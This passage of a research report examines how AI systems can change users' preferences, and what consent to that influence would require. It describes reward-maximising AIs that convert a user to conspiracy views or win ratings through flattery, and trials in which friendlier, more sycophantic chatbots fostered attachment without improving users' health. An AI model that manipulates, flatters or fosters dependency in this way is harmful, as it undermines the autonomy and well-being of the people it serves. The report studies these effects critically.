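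Once the scoring can change, "maximise the total score" no longer has one meaning. Write a₀, a₁ and a₂ for the AI's actions over three steps, and R₀, R₁, R₂ and R₃ for the person's way of scoring at the start and after each step. The three simplest objectives are:

- **initial reward**, R₀(a₀) + R₀(a₁) + R₀(a₂), in which the person as she was at the start scores everything;
- **real-time reward**, R₀(a₀) + R₁(a₁) + R₂(a₂), in which she scores each action as she is when it happens;
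- **final reward**, R₃(a₀) + R₃(a₁) + R₃(a₂), in which she scores everything looking back from the end.

Developers already train systems in ways that roughly correspond to all of these. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them is close to initial reward. Chatbot companies commonly have people compare finished answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer, which resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain flattery and false confidence in chatbots, since an answer can win the comparison by influencing the person judging it.

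### Bob and the conspiracy videos

At each step, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing lets him go back to normal. Ordinary Bob scores each exposure at −100, but Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100 and doesn't want the AI to stop. The sums below score doing nothing at 10 for ordinary Bob and −100 for the conspiracy theorist, using the scores from a mathematically identical example in the same paper.

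Each cell gives the total if the AI never shows the content, followed by the total if it always does.

| Who scores the actions | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | 10, −100 | 20, −200 | 30, −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | 10, −100 | 20, 0 | 30, 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 10, 100 | 20, 200 | 30, 300 |

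Mixed plans, such as showing the content once and then stopping, never beat both of these. If the AI optimizes initial reward, it always leaves Bob alone. If it optimizes final reward, it converts him even when it has only one step, because one exposure makes him approve of having been exposed.

Real-time reward favours different plans depending on how long the interaction lasts, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Over two steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 0, because his +100 afterwards cancels his −100 beforehand, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, converting him scores higher, and every further step widens the gap. If doing nothing scored 0 per step instead of 10, the two plans would tie at two steps and the winners at other lengths would stay the same.

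Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of cases, in which an AI can permanently switch a person from one way of scoring to another. If the person's long-run average score after the switch would be clearly higher than any the AI could get without it, then an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will make the switch.

One response is that if the scores are right, converting Bob is right, because he gains more than he loses. This assumes that one Bob's dislike and the other Bob's pleasure are measured on the same scale. Perhaps ordinary Bob should have reported an objection large enough to outweigh all the later enjoyment. But then the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score to match, and neither would have a reason to stop raising his score.

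Developers could also make the AI plan only a step or two ahead. That would work in Bob's case under real-time reward. It doesn't prevent clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, because a system that plans one step ahead ignores that loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Planning further ahead can therefore remove one kind of unwelcome influence while rewarding another.

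### Derek the poet, and being held to an old wish

Carroll and colleagues have two objections to letting the person's judgement at the start decide everything, as Bob's case might suggest we should. They illustrate one with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't writing, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

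Under initial reward, the assistant gets Derek to write poetry and keeps him at it, because his original self gives every day of poetry a high score. But his present self scores each of those days at −10, so the assistant has made him miserable by doing what he originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues point out that in examples like this, the person's later unhappiness can grow without limit while the original score stays high.

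Derek's case also shows that an AI can change someone by serving his original preferences. The assistant was not trying to make him dislike poetry. But the life he wanted would turn him into a man who didn't want it, so the best way to satisfy his original preferences was to change him into that man.

Not everyone would side with the unhappy poet. People train for medicine or raise children through years they don't enjoy, and some of them would be right to ignore the daily scores. But they can stop, whereas Derek's assistant would keep pushing him after he concluded it was a mistake.

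The other objection is that initial reward can trap people, an effect that Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. The AI will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he stopped believing the theories, it would convert him back, because his new opinion has no weight in the total. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, since by then he would say he wants things to stay as they are. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient likes while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging them after he might have begun to question them.

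### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Their own is the most cautious. It allows only policies that are "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the expected total score is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among those policies, the AI should pick one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

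This condition protects Bob. Over three steps, ordinary Bob values constant exposure at −300 and inaction at 30, so he can veto the exposure. Derek's assistant also leaves him alone, because the unhappy poet has a veto.

The condition often prevents the AI from doing anything. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always meets the condition, so in real situations an AI following it would probably do nothing most of the time. Carroll and colleagues concede the point, and say that where only inaction meets the condition, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all.

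A more specific problem is which of a person's preferences can veto a change. The woman who wants to care less about work would still rate an evening of unanswered email badly today. Her wish to change is a meta-preference, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. The habit she wants to lose could therefore block the help she asked for, just as an addict's craving would block his plan to quit.

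Unanimity can also be too permissive. In another of their examples, a man called Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves, judging by their own targets and worries, rate this at least as highly as being left alone, so the unanimity condition allows the AI to frighten him. Carroll and colleagues list this result as hard to assess. Charlie might well object to being made anxious, even though he wanted to drink more water.

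### Permission is different from a goal

Prior consent resembles initial reward because both give authority to the person as she was before the change. If they were the same, Derek's case would count against the whole idea of asking first. The comparison that follows is this report's own, not Carroll and colleagues'.

The main difference is that consent permits or forbids an action, whereas an AI maximises an objective. If Derek agrees to daily encouragement, his assistant may encourage him but doesn't have to, and he can withdraw his agreement if he finds that he hates the life. Under initial reward, the assistant tries to satisfy his early wish as much as possible, so stopping would always count as a loss.

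Consent therefore has to work alongside some other goal, and one of the eight objectives suggests how. Under it, the AI maximises real-time reward, provided that the person's way of scoring develops exactly as it would have without the AI. That condition forbids all influence, including the kind people want. A consent version could instead let her scoring depart from that course only in ways she agreed to beforehand. Bob would refuse, and the AI would leave him alone even when converting him would raise total reward. Derek might agree, but an assistant that also attended to his current satisfaction would have no reason to keep him at his desk once he was miserable.

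Consent can also cover the method. Charlie's early score measures only how much he drinks and how he feels, so an AI could score well by frightening him. If the AI had to describe its plan to him first, he could accept the target but reject the use of fear.

Prior consent compares less well when the concern is lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when someone first asks him, he will refuse any influence that might change his mind, and the test will protect beliefs that he may have acquired from another AI system. The test wouldn't permit an AI to pull him back if he later changed his mind on his own. But he could consent to that in advance, by asking the AI to keep him loyal to his beliefs whatever he says in a moment of doubt. That would be a self-binding directive without the illness that normally justifies one. An AI should refuse to enforce it, which means that a competent person's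 right to withdraw has to outrank what he agreed to earlier.

Prior consent does help with a difficulty that Carroll and colleagues raise in a counterpart to Bob's example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. The scores and transitions match Bob's exactly, yet many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy feed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone can't determine the right answer. They also worry that nudging Diana is paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

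It would help to know whether Diana signed up for a training app that would nudge her when she was tired. If she did, that decision still counts when she is tired and on the couch, though she should be able to turn the nudges off. If the app started nudging her without being asked, her later enthusiasm proves no more than Bob's does. The model leaves this out because it begins with Diana already on the couch.

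### Approval at the end as a condition

Kanwal and Tran regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and they don't want AI systems to avoid it. They argue that people form preferences partly through using things, so developers should limit how an AI changes its users. They propose that the system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within several limits, which they call meta-preferences, although these are rules for the system and not necessarily a particular user's wishes.

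One of the limits is reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events, meaning the person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences along with everything the AI did. Let θ_T be her preferences at the end. The quantity D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back with those preferences. It is high if she would prefer some change to the course of events that was readily available. An AI's policy is acceptable only if

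> D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of regret that the designers are willing to tolerate.

The limit handles Derek's case well. As an unhappy poet, he would have preferred the obvious alternative, so his regret is high and the policy fails. The limit also improves on final reward, because a system only has to keep regret low and gains nothing extra by making someone's approval more enthusiastic.

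After three exposures, Bob is a conspiracy theorist who would change nothing about the last three steps. His regret is zero, so the policy passes. Leaving him alone also passes, since ordinary Bob has no complaint. The limit on regret allows both policies because it doesn't depend on how the person at the end came to approve. An AI can stay within it by treating someone well or by changing her so that she doesn't mind how she is treated.

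The word "reflective" suggests that she has stepped back and thought about it, but the formula requires only that she has reached the end. Kanwal and Tran say they chose a fixed end point for simplicity, and that designers could instead look for endorsement over a period or count regret with some discounting. A longer period would catch people whose enthusiasm wears off, but not a stable conversion like Bob's, because he would give the same answer every month.

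They also propose a limit that forbids a system from making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. That would probably protect Bob, since conspiracy theories are usually false. It wouldn't protect the woman whose assistant kept making remarks about rest and boundaries while it helped with her email, because nobody told her anything untrue. She has also come to like her quieter life.

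Her protection would have to come from the limit that Kanwal and Tran place on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. But if she and the woman who asked for help in caring less ended up with the same preferences, a limit on the size of the change would treat them alike, because they would differ only in what they had agreed to beforehand.

Designers could require prior consent as well as reflective endorsement. Bob's conversion would fail this test because he never agreed to it, and Derek's career would fail because he came to regret it. The Dutch patient's case is harder. He agreed beforehand, but he would still be manic at the end of his life in the hospital, so his final preferences would be formed in that state. If he said he was happy there, his doctors could hardly rely on it, and if he asked to leave, they would have to decide whether to adjust the stimulator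 and ask him again.

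## What do AI systems do to users' preferences, and do users agree to it?

Bob, Derek and Diana are invented, so their cases can't tell us how much real AI systems change people. The most careful measurements come from Britain. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model adjusted to pursue friendship or closeness with its user. One trial had 2,028 participants and lasted four weeks. The other gave 1,506 participants a single session and asked them more questions a month later.

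### Setting the dose

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's friendliness by measured amounts, as a pharmacologist varies a dose. Written instructions such as "be warm" are a poor way to do this, because a user can ask the chatbot to stop. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following written instructions shifted by around 4 points on a 10-point friendliness scale, while a model they had adjusted internally shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

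They made the internal adjustment with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers that represent the conversation so far. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, the researchers added a list of their own:

> h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own list of numbers, v is the steering vector, h′ is what the next layer receives, and λ is the dose. To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies written by other language models, with one friendly and one distant reply in each pair. They then trained v until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

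At λ = 0 the model behaves as its developers released it. At λ = 1 it expresses emotions, claims experiences it can't have had and tells the user more and more about itself, and at λ = −1 it is formal and cold. In a calibration study, 297 people noticed that friendliness rose with λ, while the replies stayed coherent. The main trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

The dose also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may be an effect of sycophancy.

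### Enjoyment fell while attachment grew

In the four-week trial, UK adults chatted with one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a model that either did or did not remember earlier chats. Of those who started, 91 percent stayed until the final day, and dropout rates were similar across versions.

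The table gives the average difference, in points out of 100, between people using the friendly versions (λ above 0) and people using the distant ones (λ below 0).

| What participants rated | Friendly minus distant |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
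| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The ratings behind these averages changed over the month. In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month, while ratings of the distant versions rose by 0.19 points a session. About half of the narrowing came from participants finding the distant versions more engaging over time.

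Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier models. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them declined, also faster with the friendlier models. Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a separation between wanting and liking, which psychologists know from addiction, where people keep pursuing something they enjoy less.

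Most of the extra sadness appeared in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it could be the ordinary feeling of finishing a month's routine. To avoid relying only on self-reports, the researchers offered participants extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent took it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of chats as after a single session, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. On average, users of the friendly versions were no more likely to say goodbye than users of the distant ones.

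The researchers also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed. Twenty-three percent now wanted the AI more and liked it less, which looks like the beginning of dependency. That figure includes people who talked to the coldest models. Giving people a friendly version instead of a distant one added about one such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the friendly version also discussed emotional topics.

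The clearest preference shift in the trial was a modest increase in demand for AI companionship. People who had used a friendly version of the AI said they were more likely to seek it in future, even after the researchers adjusted for what they had said beforehand. A single session had no such effect a month later. The AI raised this demand among people who had mostly signed up to earn £12 an hour.

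### More friendliness was not always more effective

Enjoyment, attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5, and then declined. At λ = 1, participants liked the model less and grew less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this decline to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

They also compared existing products with the doses in the trials. An automated grader scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and friendliness rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of λ = 0.28, closest to the trial dose of 0.5. The match is rough because the grader saw only one reply to each of 100 test prompts.

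The most enjoyable dose also produced the most attachment. The ratings that developers use in training usually come from short exchanges, where friendly models have their biggest advantage. A company that followed only those ratings would probably drift towards the dose that makes people most attached, without anyone intending it.

### No lasting benefit to health

Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. People with friendly versions and people with distant ones ended up with the same emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a margin of error of 0.05. For social health the difference was 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. The ranges are narrow, so the trial would probably have detected even a small average benefit. It was not designed for people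 in crisis, who might gain more or suffer more.

Participants felt better immediately after talking to the friendly versions, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect faded over the weeks. Those who discussed personal matters for a month finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that this difference arose because talking about politics helped people, not because talking about their feelings hurt them. The researchers see this as a lost opportunity, since people might have benefited from spending the same ten minutes differently.

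This trade-off differs from the one a patient accepts with an antidepressant. A patient who becomes emotionally numb may have escaped severe depression in exchange, while the average user of a friendly chatbot got a few pleasant minutes and a stronger desire for more of them.

### What did the participants agree to?

Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent from all participants, and ethics committees at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. A button let participants end any chat and report harm, and each week the researchers sent them reading, such as National Health Service pages on emotional problems. At the end, the researchers explained what the study was about, including theories of why people become attached to machines.

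Because that explanation came last, participants probably didn't know beforehand that the researchers were measuring whether they would become attached. Psychologists often withhold such aims because people who know them answer differently. So the participants agreed to talk to an AI every day for a month, which is different from agreeing to come away wanting an AI more. 93 percent said they had enjoyed the study, but a person can enjoy a study and still dislike one of its effects on her.

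In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers had chatbots lean towards Republican or Democratic views, or stay neutral, and deliberately left the study's purpose off the consent form. Afterwards they explained the purpose and offered to delete anyone's data, and nobody accepted. Deleting the data wouldn't have reversed any change in participants' opinions, so the fact that nobody accepted is little evidence of whether they minded the influence.

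### Brief conversations about morals and money

The four-week trial took its last measurements in the final session, so it can't show whether attachment fades or lasts after the chats stop. The effects of a brain stimulator mostly fade when doctors switch it off, while some people report lasting changes after psychedelics.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) points towards the second possibility. Participants rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot for about five minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while subtly pushing ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, without ever stating the direction. This is close to the case of the woman whose assistant slipped remarks about rest into help with her email, except that here the researchers planned the influence.

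People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time anyway, so a change in ratings is evidence of influence only if it is larger than the change after an ordinary chat. Judging one event more harshly is also a smaller change than adopting a new value. A person might decide that a particular lie was worse than she had thought while caring about honesty as much as before.

Studies that measure what people do, rather than what they say, disagree about AI's influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional charity canvassers for real donations. When told to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, it did better than the professionals. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize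 between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how they behaved.

The canvassing model was instructed to raise money, while the human advisers in the lottery study only had to advise people who asked. How much an AI changes behaviour may depend a lot on whether someone has told it to. Neither result shows a preference shift, since someone who gives £10 after hearing what bed nets cost may have cared about malaria all along and learned something useful.

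### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments show what a chatbot can do to people under set conditions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Sharma and colleagues' central term is situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is only scrub, pressure her without her noticing into the view that jobs should override the environment, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express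 what she thinks. The pressure case is closest to a preference shift, although by "values" they mean a person's lasting principles, not her everyday likes.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to the potential a doctor has because he controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient, whether or not he abuses that position. Similarly, they rate a conversation as having severe potential to distort value judgements if the user systematically relies on the AI to make her moral judgements, whatever the AI recommends.

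A smaller model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model rating of "severe" counts as agreeing with a human rating of "moderate".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was less common, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of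 those on software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but detected no case in which a user's value judgements had been distorted. This doesn't show that it never happens, because someone whose values have changed has no reason to say that her new values are wrong.

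### What the transcripts cannot show

A transcript can't show what caused a user's belief. Some users in the study described elaborate persecution by relatives or government agencies, and the AI repeatedly agreed with them. Those users often already suspected this before the conversation and kept asking for confirmation. The AI may have strengthened their beliefs, but nobody knows what they would have believed after a week without it. A randomised trial answers that kind of question by giving some people a different version of the AI.

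Each rating also covers a single conversation. A slow change like the midnight emailer's, made of small remarks over a year, might never produce a conversation that a classifier would flag. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a lower bound because people who regret acting on an AI's advice may never go back and say so.

The researchers found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why. Their evidence for this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

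### Approval at the time, and regret later

In the study's user ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what is good for people, or that people may really want to defer to someone. Both could be true, and a user in trouble might also be grateful for any definite answer.

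Some users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and later told it they regretted relying on it, in phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". To protect users' privacy, the quotations in the study's summaries are illustrative, not word for word.

These phrases sound like those of the Parkinson's patients who no longer felt like themselves after surgery, but those patients felt that they had changed, whereas the users had kept their own standards and noticed that a message failed to meet them. The users' regret is fairly trustworthy because it comes from the same judgement they had before. For the same reason, counting regrets will mostly find people whose preferences the AI did not change. A user whose values had shifted along with the message would have felt that it *was* her.

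Users, like patients, can approve of a change in the moment without noticing what is wrong with it. Adrian was delighted with his brain stimulation, but his wife had to point out its drawbacks. In their AI studies, Kirk et al. and Sharma et al. relied on what users said, typed or clicked, and neither team asked a spouse or friend whether the user had changed.

Bhat, at Northwestern University, came closer to patient interviews by surveying 344 users of Character.AI, a service for role-play with invented characters. Some users described projecting an identity onto a character, using it in place of other emotional support, or feeling confused about boundaries. An anonymous survey can't show how common such experiences are, but this one suggests that people who knowingly choose a companion app may still be affected in ways they didn't expect.

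### What users agree to now

Most people who turn to AI for company haven't chosen a companion app. In the survey before Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 33 percent of participants said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Many had probably signed up for help with something else.

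To use an AI system, a user accepts terms of service, which typically set a minimum age, forbid certain uses, cover what the company may do with conversations, and warn that answers can be wrong. To decide whether she wants a daily confidant, she would also need to know that a month of friendly chats tends to make people want more of them without improving their health. That is material information in the sense of *Montgomery*, at least for a lonely user, and until recently nobody had measured this effect.

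OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forms of reliance are acceptable if the person would endorse them on reflection. The standard example is a person who wants working code and has no interest in learning to write it. Endorsement on reflection is a better standard than satisfaction, because a user can be satisfied with an evening of flattery and later wish she had spent it differently.

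However, the model or the company that trained it predicts what the user would endorse instead of having her endorse it, and the prediction may be systematically wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

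Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It probably wouldn't protect the emailer in the second version of the case, because nobody deceived her and it is hard to call a quieter life significant harm.

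Consent is not one of the ban's conditions, so a company can't avoid the ban just by getting users to agree. The Act's preamble does mention consent when it exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that follows medical standards. It gives the patient's explicit consent as an example of those standards. European lawmakers therefore treated consent as part of what separates therapy from manipulation, but they applied the idea only to medicine.

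New York law requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users at regular intervals that they aren't talking to a person. California law requires a notice where a reasonable person might be misled, and reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The reminders address the mistake of taking a chatbot for a person, but Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached to an AI while knowing it was one.

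### Do people want AI to influence them?

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It analyses 1,500 responses to an older survey, PRISM, in which English-speaking online workers in 75 countries described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. Eighteen percent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, making this the most often rejected trait. Only 12 of the 1,500 wanted such an AI.

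The survey didn't ask about influence, so the other 82 percent mostly just didn't mention it. People wrote about 40 words on whatever came to mind, and 18 percent is a lot for a subject raised unprompted. But the category combines two complaints. Some respondents wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", which is an objection to steering. Others wanted it to be neutral and objective, and a person can want neutral news without having any view on whether an assistant may help her change a habit. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, so the percentage could change by several points with different coders.

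Respondents were more divided on friendliness. Forty-three wanted an AI that seeks a relationship and 15 rejected the idea. On whether AI should seem human, 131 were in favour and 76 against, and one or two of the objectors feared that it might replace human relationships. Because of these differences, no single setting of λ would suit all respondents.

Many respondents added conditions to their rules. One wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another would allow abusive language if someone expressly requested it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the usual training method, in which people pick the better of two replies, can't record the difference between what an AI should do by default and what it may do on request. These respondents were talking about style, but the midnight emailer's two cases differ in the same way.

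## Which consent practices could be used before an AI system influences someone?

A user who asks a chatbot to swear at her can tell within a minute whether she likes it, and can ask it to stop. Consenting to a change in what she wants is harder, because she may not notice the change happening and may not mind it afterward. Doctors and researchers have developed several ways to ask for consent to such changes beforehand, but designed them for patients.

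### Telling people how they might change

Smith and Sisti (2021) note in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that most consent conversations in psychiatry are short. A doctor prescribing an SSRI can cover the common side effects and the rare dangerous ones in a few minutes. They think this is enough because SSRIs change personality less than psychedelics do, though patients who felt emotionally numb on SSRIs might disagree. For psilocybin, Smith and Sisti propose "enhanced consent", in which the doctor also discusses possible shifts in personality and worldview, rare mental health risks, and whether the therapist may hold the patient's hand.

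In the sample wording, the doctor tells the patient that she may become more spiritual even if she isn't now, that her family may see her as different, and that the benefits may depend on these changes. The doctor then asks, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?" This question may help her more than the warnings do, because she answers it based on her current values.

A companion app could ask something similar before the first chat. Based on Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, its developer could use a single phone screen to warn a new user that she may come to want more AI company without feeling any better, and ask whether she would mind that.

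But that message would be based on one trial of one model. Developers replace their models often, and the effect in the trial depended on how friendly the model was, so an accurate warning could be wrong a few months later. Jacobs objected that disclosing the facts about psilocybin can't convey what it would be like to live with new values. Consent to AI influence has a further problem, because the facts to be disclosed are often missing.

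Kious and colleagues would excuse a doctor who tells her patient everything she knows. A developer has a weaker claim to that excuse, because it made the product and could run a trial before releasing it. A developer that has never looked for preference shifts can't truthfully say there are none.

Timing is a harder problem. A psilocybin patient has an appointment, but the midnight emailer, in the second version of her case, opened an app to fix some drafts, so nobody could have known which day to warn her. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a catalogue of reasons why influence can be wrong, helps a little by separating secrecy about intent from secrecy about means. For example, someone may know that a video company wants to keep her watching without knowing that its software does so by recommending steadily more conspiratorial videos.

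When someone starts using an assistant, the company can disclose its intentions, such as whether it trained the assistant to prolong conversations, even if it can't predict the effects. It could also make a new disclosure at some later points, for instance when a user turns on long-term memory or an employer instructs the assistant to encourage a habit. These disclosures wouldn't cover gradual changes that nobody intended.

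Smith and Sisti consider the objection that disclosure could weaken the treatment. Psilocybin may work partly by making patients suggestible, and a patient who knows this may become less so. Smith and Sisti reply that doctors must still disclose this effect, because some patients won't want a drug that makes them accept beliefs they would otherwise reject. The same reasoning applies to AI. If an AI's remarks about rest would stop working once the emailer knew their purpose, that is a good reason to tell her.

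A developer could also warn people about too many possible changes. Smith and Sisti write that ethicists worried about what face transplants would do to patients' social identity, and that many people now consider those worries poorly founded speculation. Listing every imaginable change would make it harder for people to notice the few that researchers have measured.

### Preparing people and checking what they understood

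Before a psilocybin session, researchers hold preparatory meetings to explain the procedure, get to know the participant, and discuss the experiences she might have and how to cope with difficult ones. Smith and Sisti want to count these meetings as part of consent, because each is another chance for the participant to understand what she has agreed to. They knew of no detailed review of what happens in these meetings, so they couldn't say how many trials already met their standard.

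A doctor can also ask the patient to explain the treatment in her own words. An AI system could do this patiently and at whatever reading level the user needs. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, recommend adapting health chatbots in this way and note that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy.

Unlike a brain surgeon, a developer could offer a sample before asking for consent. The user might talk to a friendly version of the AI for ten minutes and a plain one for ten minutes, then choose. But the sample would mislead her unless the developer also told her that the friendly version's appeal tends to fade, as it did in the four-week trial.

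The larger difficulty is that many people scroll to the bottom of the text and press "agree" to get to the app, so the company learns nothing about what they understood. Liu and Liu suggest that users can misjudge even basic terms of the arrangement. A chatbot's sympathetic manner may lead people to assume that the law keeps their conversations confidential, although the main US health privacy law generally covers only certain healthcare organisations and the firms that work for them.

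Talking with experts doesn't reliably prevent unrealistic hopes, since some Parkinson's patients still had them when they went into surgery. A few consent questions on a phone are unlikely to do better.

A check of understanding is also useless if nobody can fail it. A surgeon can postpone an operation if she finds that her patient has misunderstood it, but a company that turns away confused users may lose them to a competitor that doesn't check. Preparation seems realistic mainly for products meant to influence people, such as coaching or companion apps, because users expect some setup. The developer of such an app could make users wait overnight between seeing the explanation and starting. They would then have less reason to click through without reading, because clicking faster wouldn't get them in any sooner. Users of a general assistant would probably just dismiss the same explanation.

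### People who can't easily say no

In 1955 a Michigan court committed a man to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath", without trying him for the murder and rape of a student nurse. More than 17 years later, two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit chose him for an experiment on uncontrollable aggression. They planned to compare a hormone-suppressing drug with surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. They wanted 24 patients, but found only one suitable for the surgery.

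The man, whom the judges later called John Doe, signed a consent form. His parents signed too, though they testified that they had agreed only to exploratory electrodes. One committee approved the plan on scientific grounds, and another, made up of a law professor, a monsignor and an accountant, approved it on human rights grounds. Shortly before the operation, a man named Kaimowitz heard about the plan, told the *Detroit Free Press* and then went to court. The state withdrew the funding and the doctors dropped the study, but the judges ruled anyway because nothing prevented someone from starting it again.

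In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), three Wayne County Circuit Court judges held that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that a patient the state is holding against his will cannot give such consent to experimental brain surgery meant to change his behaviour. Law Quadrangle, a University of Michigan law publication, describes it as the first case in which a court considered whether such surgery was proper.

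The judges found problems with Doe's consent under all three requirements. Staff had made nearly every decision for him for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. The effects of the surgery were so uncertain that the judges thought nobody could knowingly consent to it. His consent form listed infection, paralysis and possible death, but not flattened emotions, which the judges described as a known result of such operations. Smith and Sisti's kind of disclosure would at least have included that risk.

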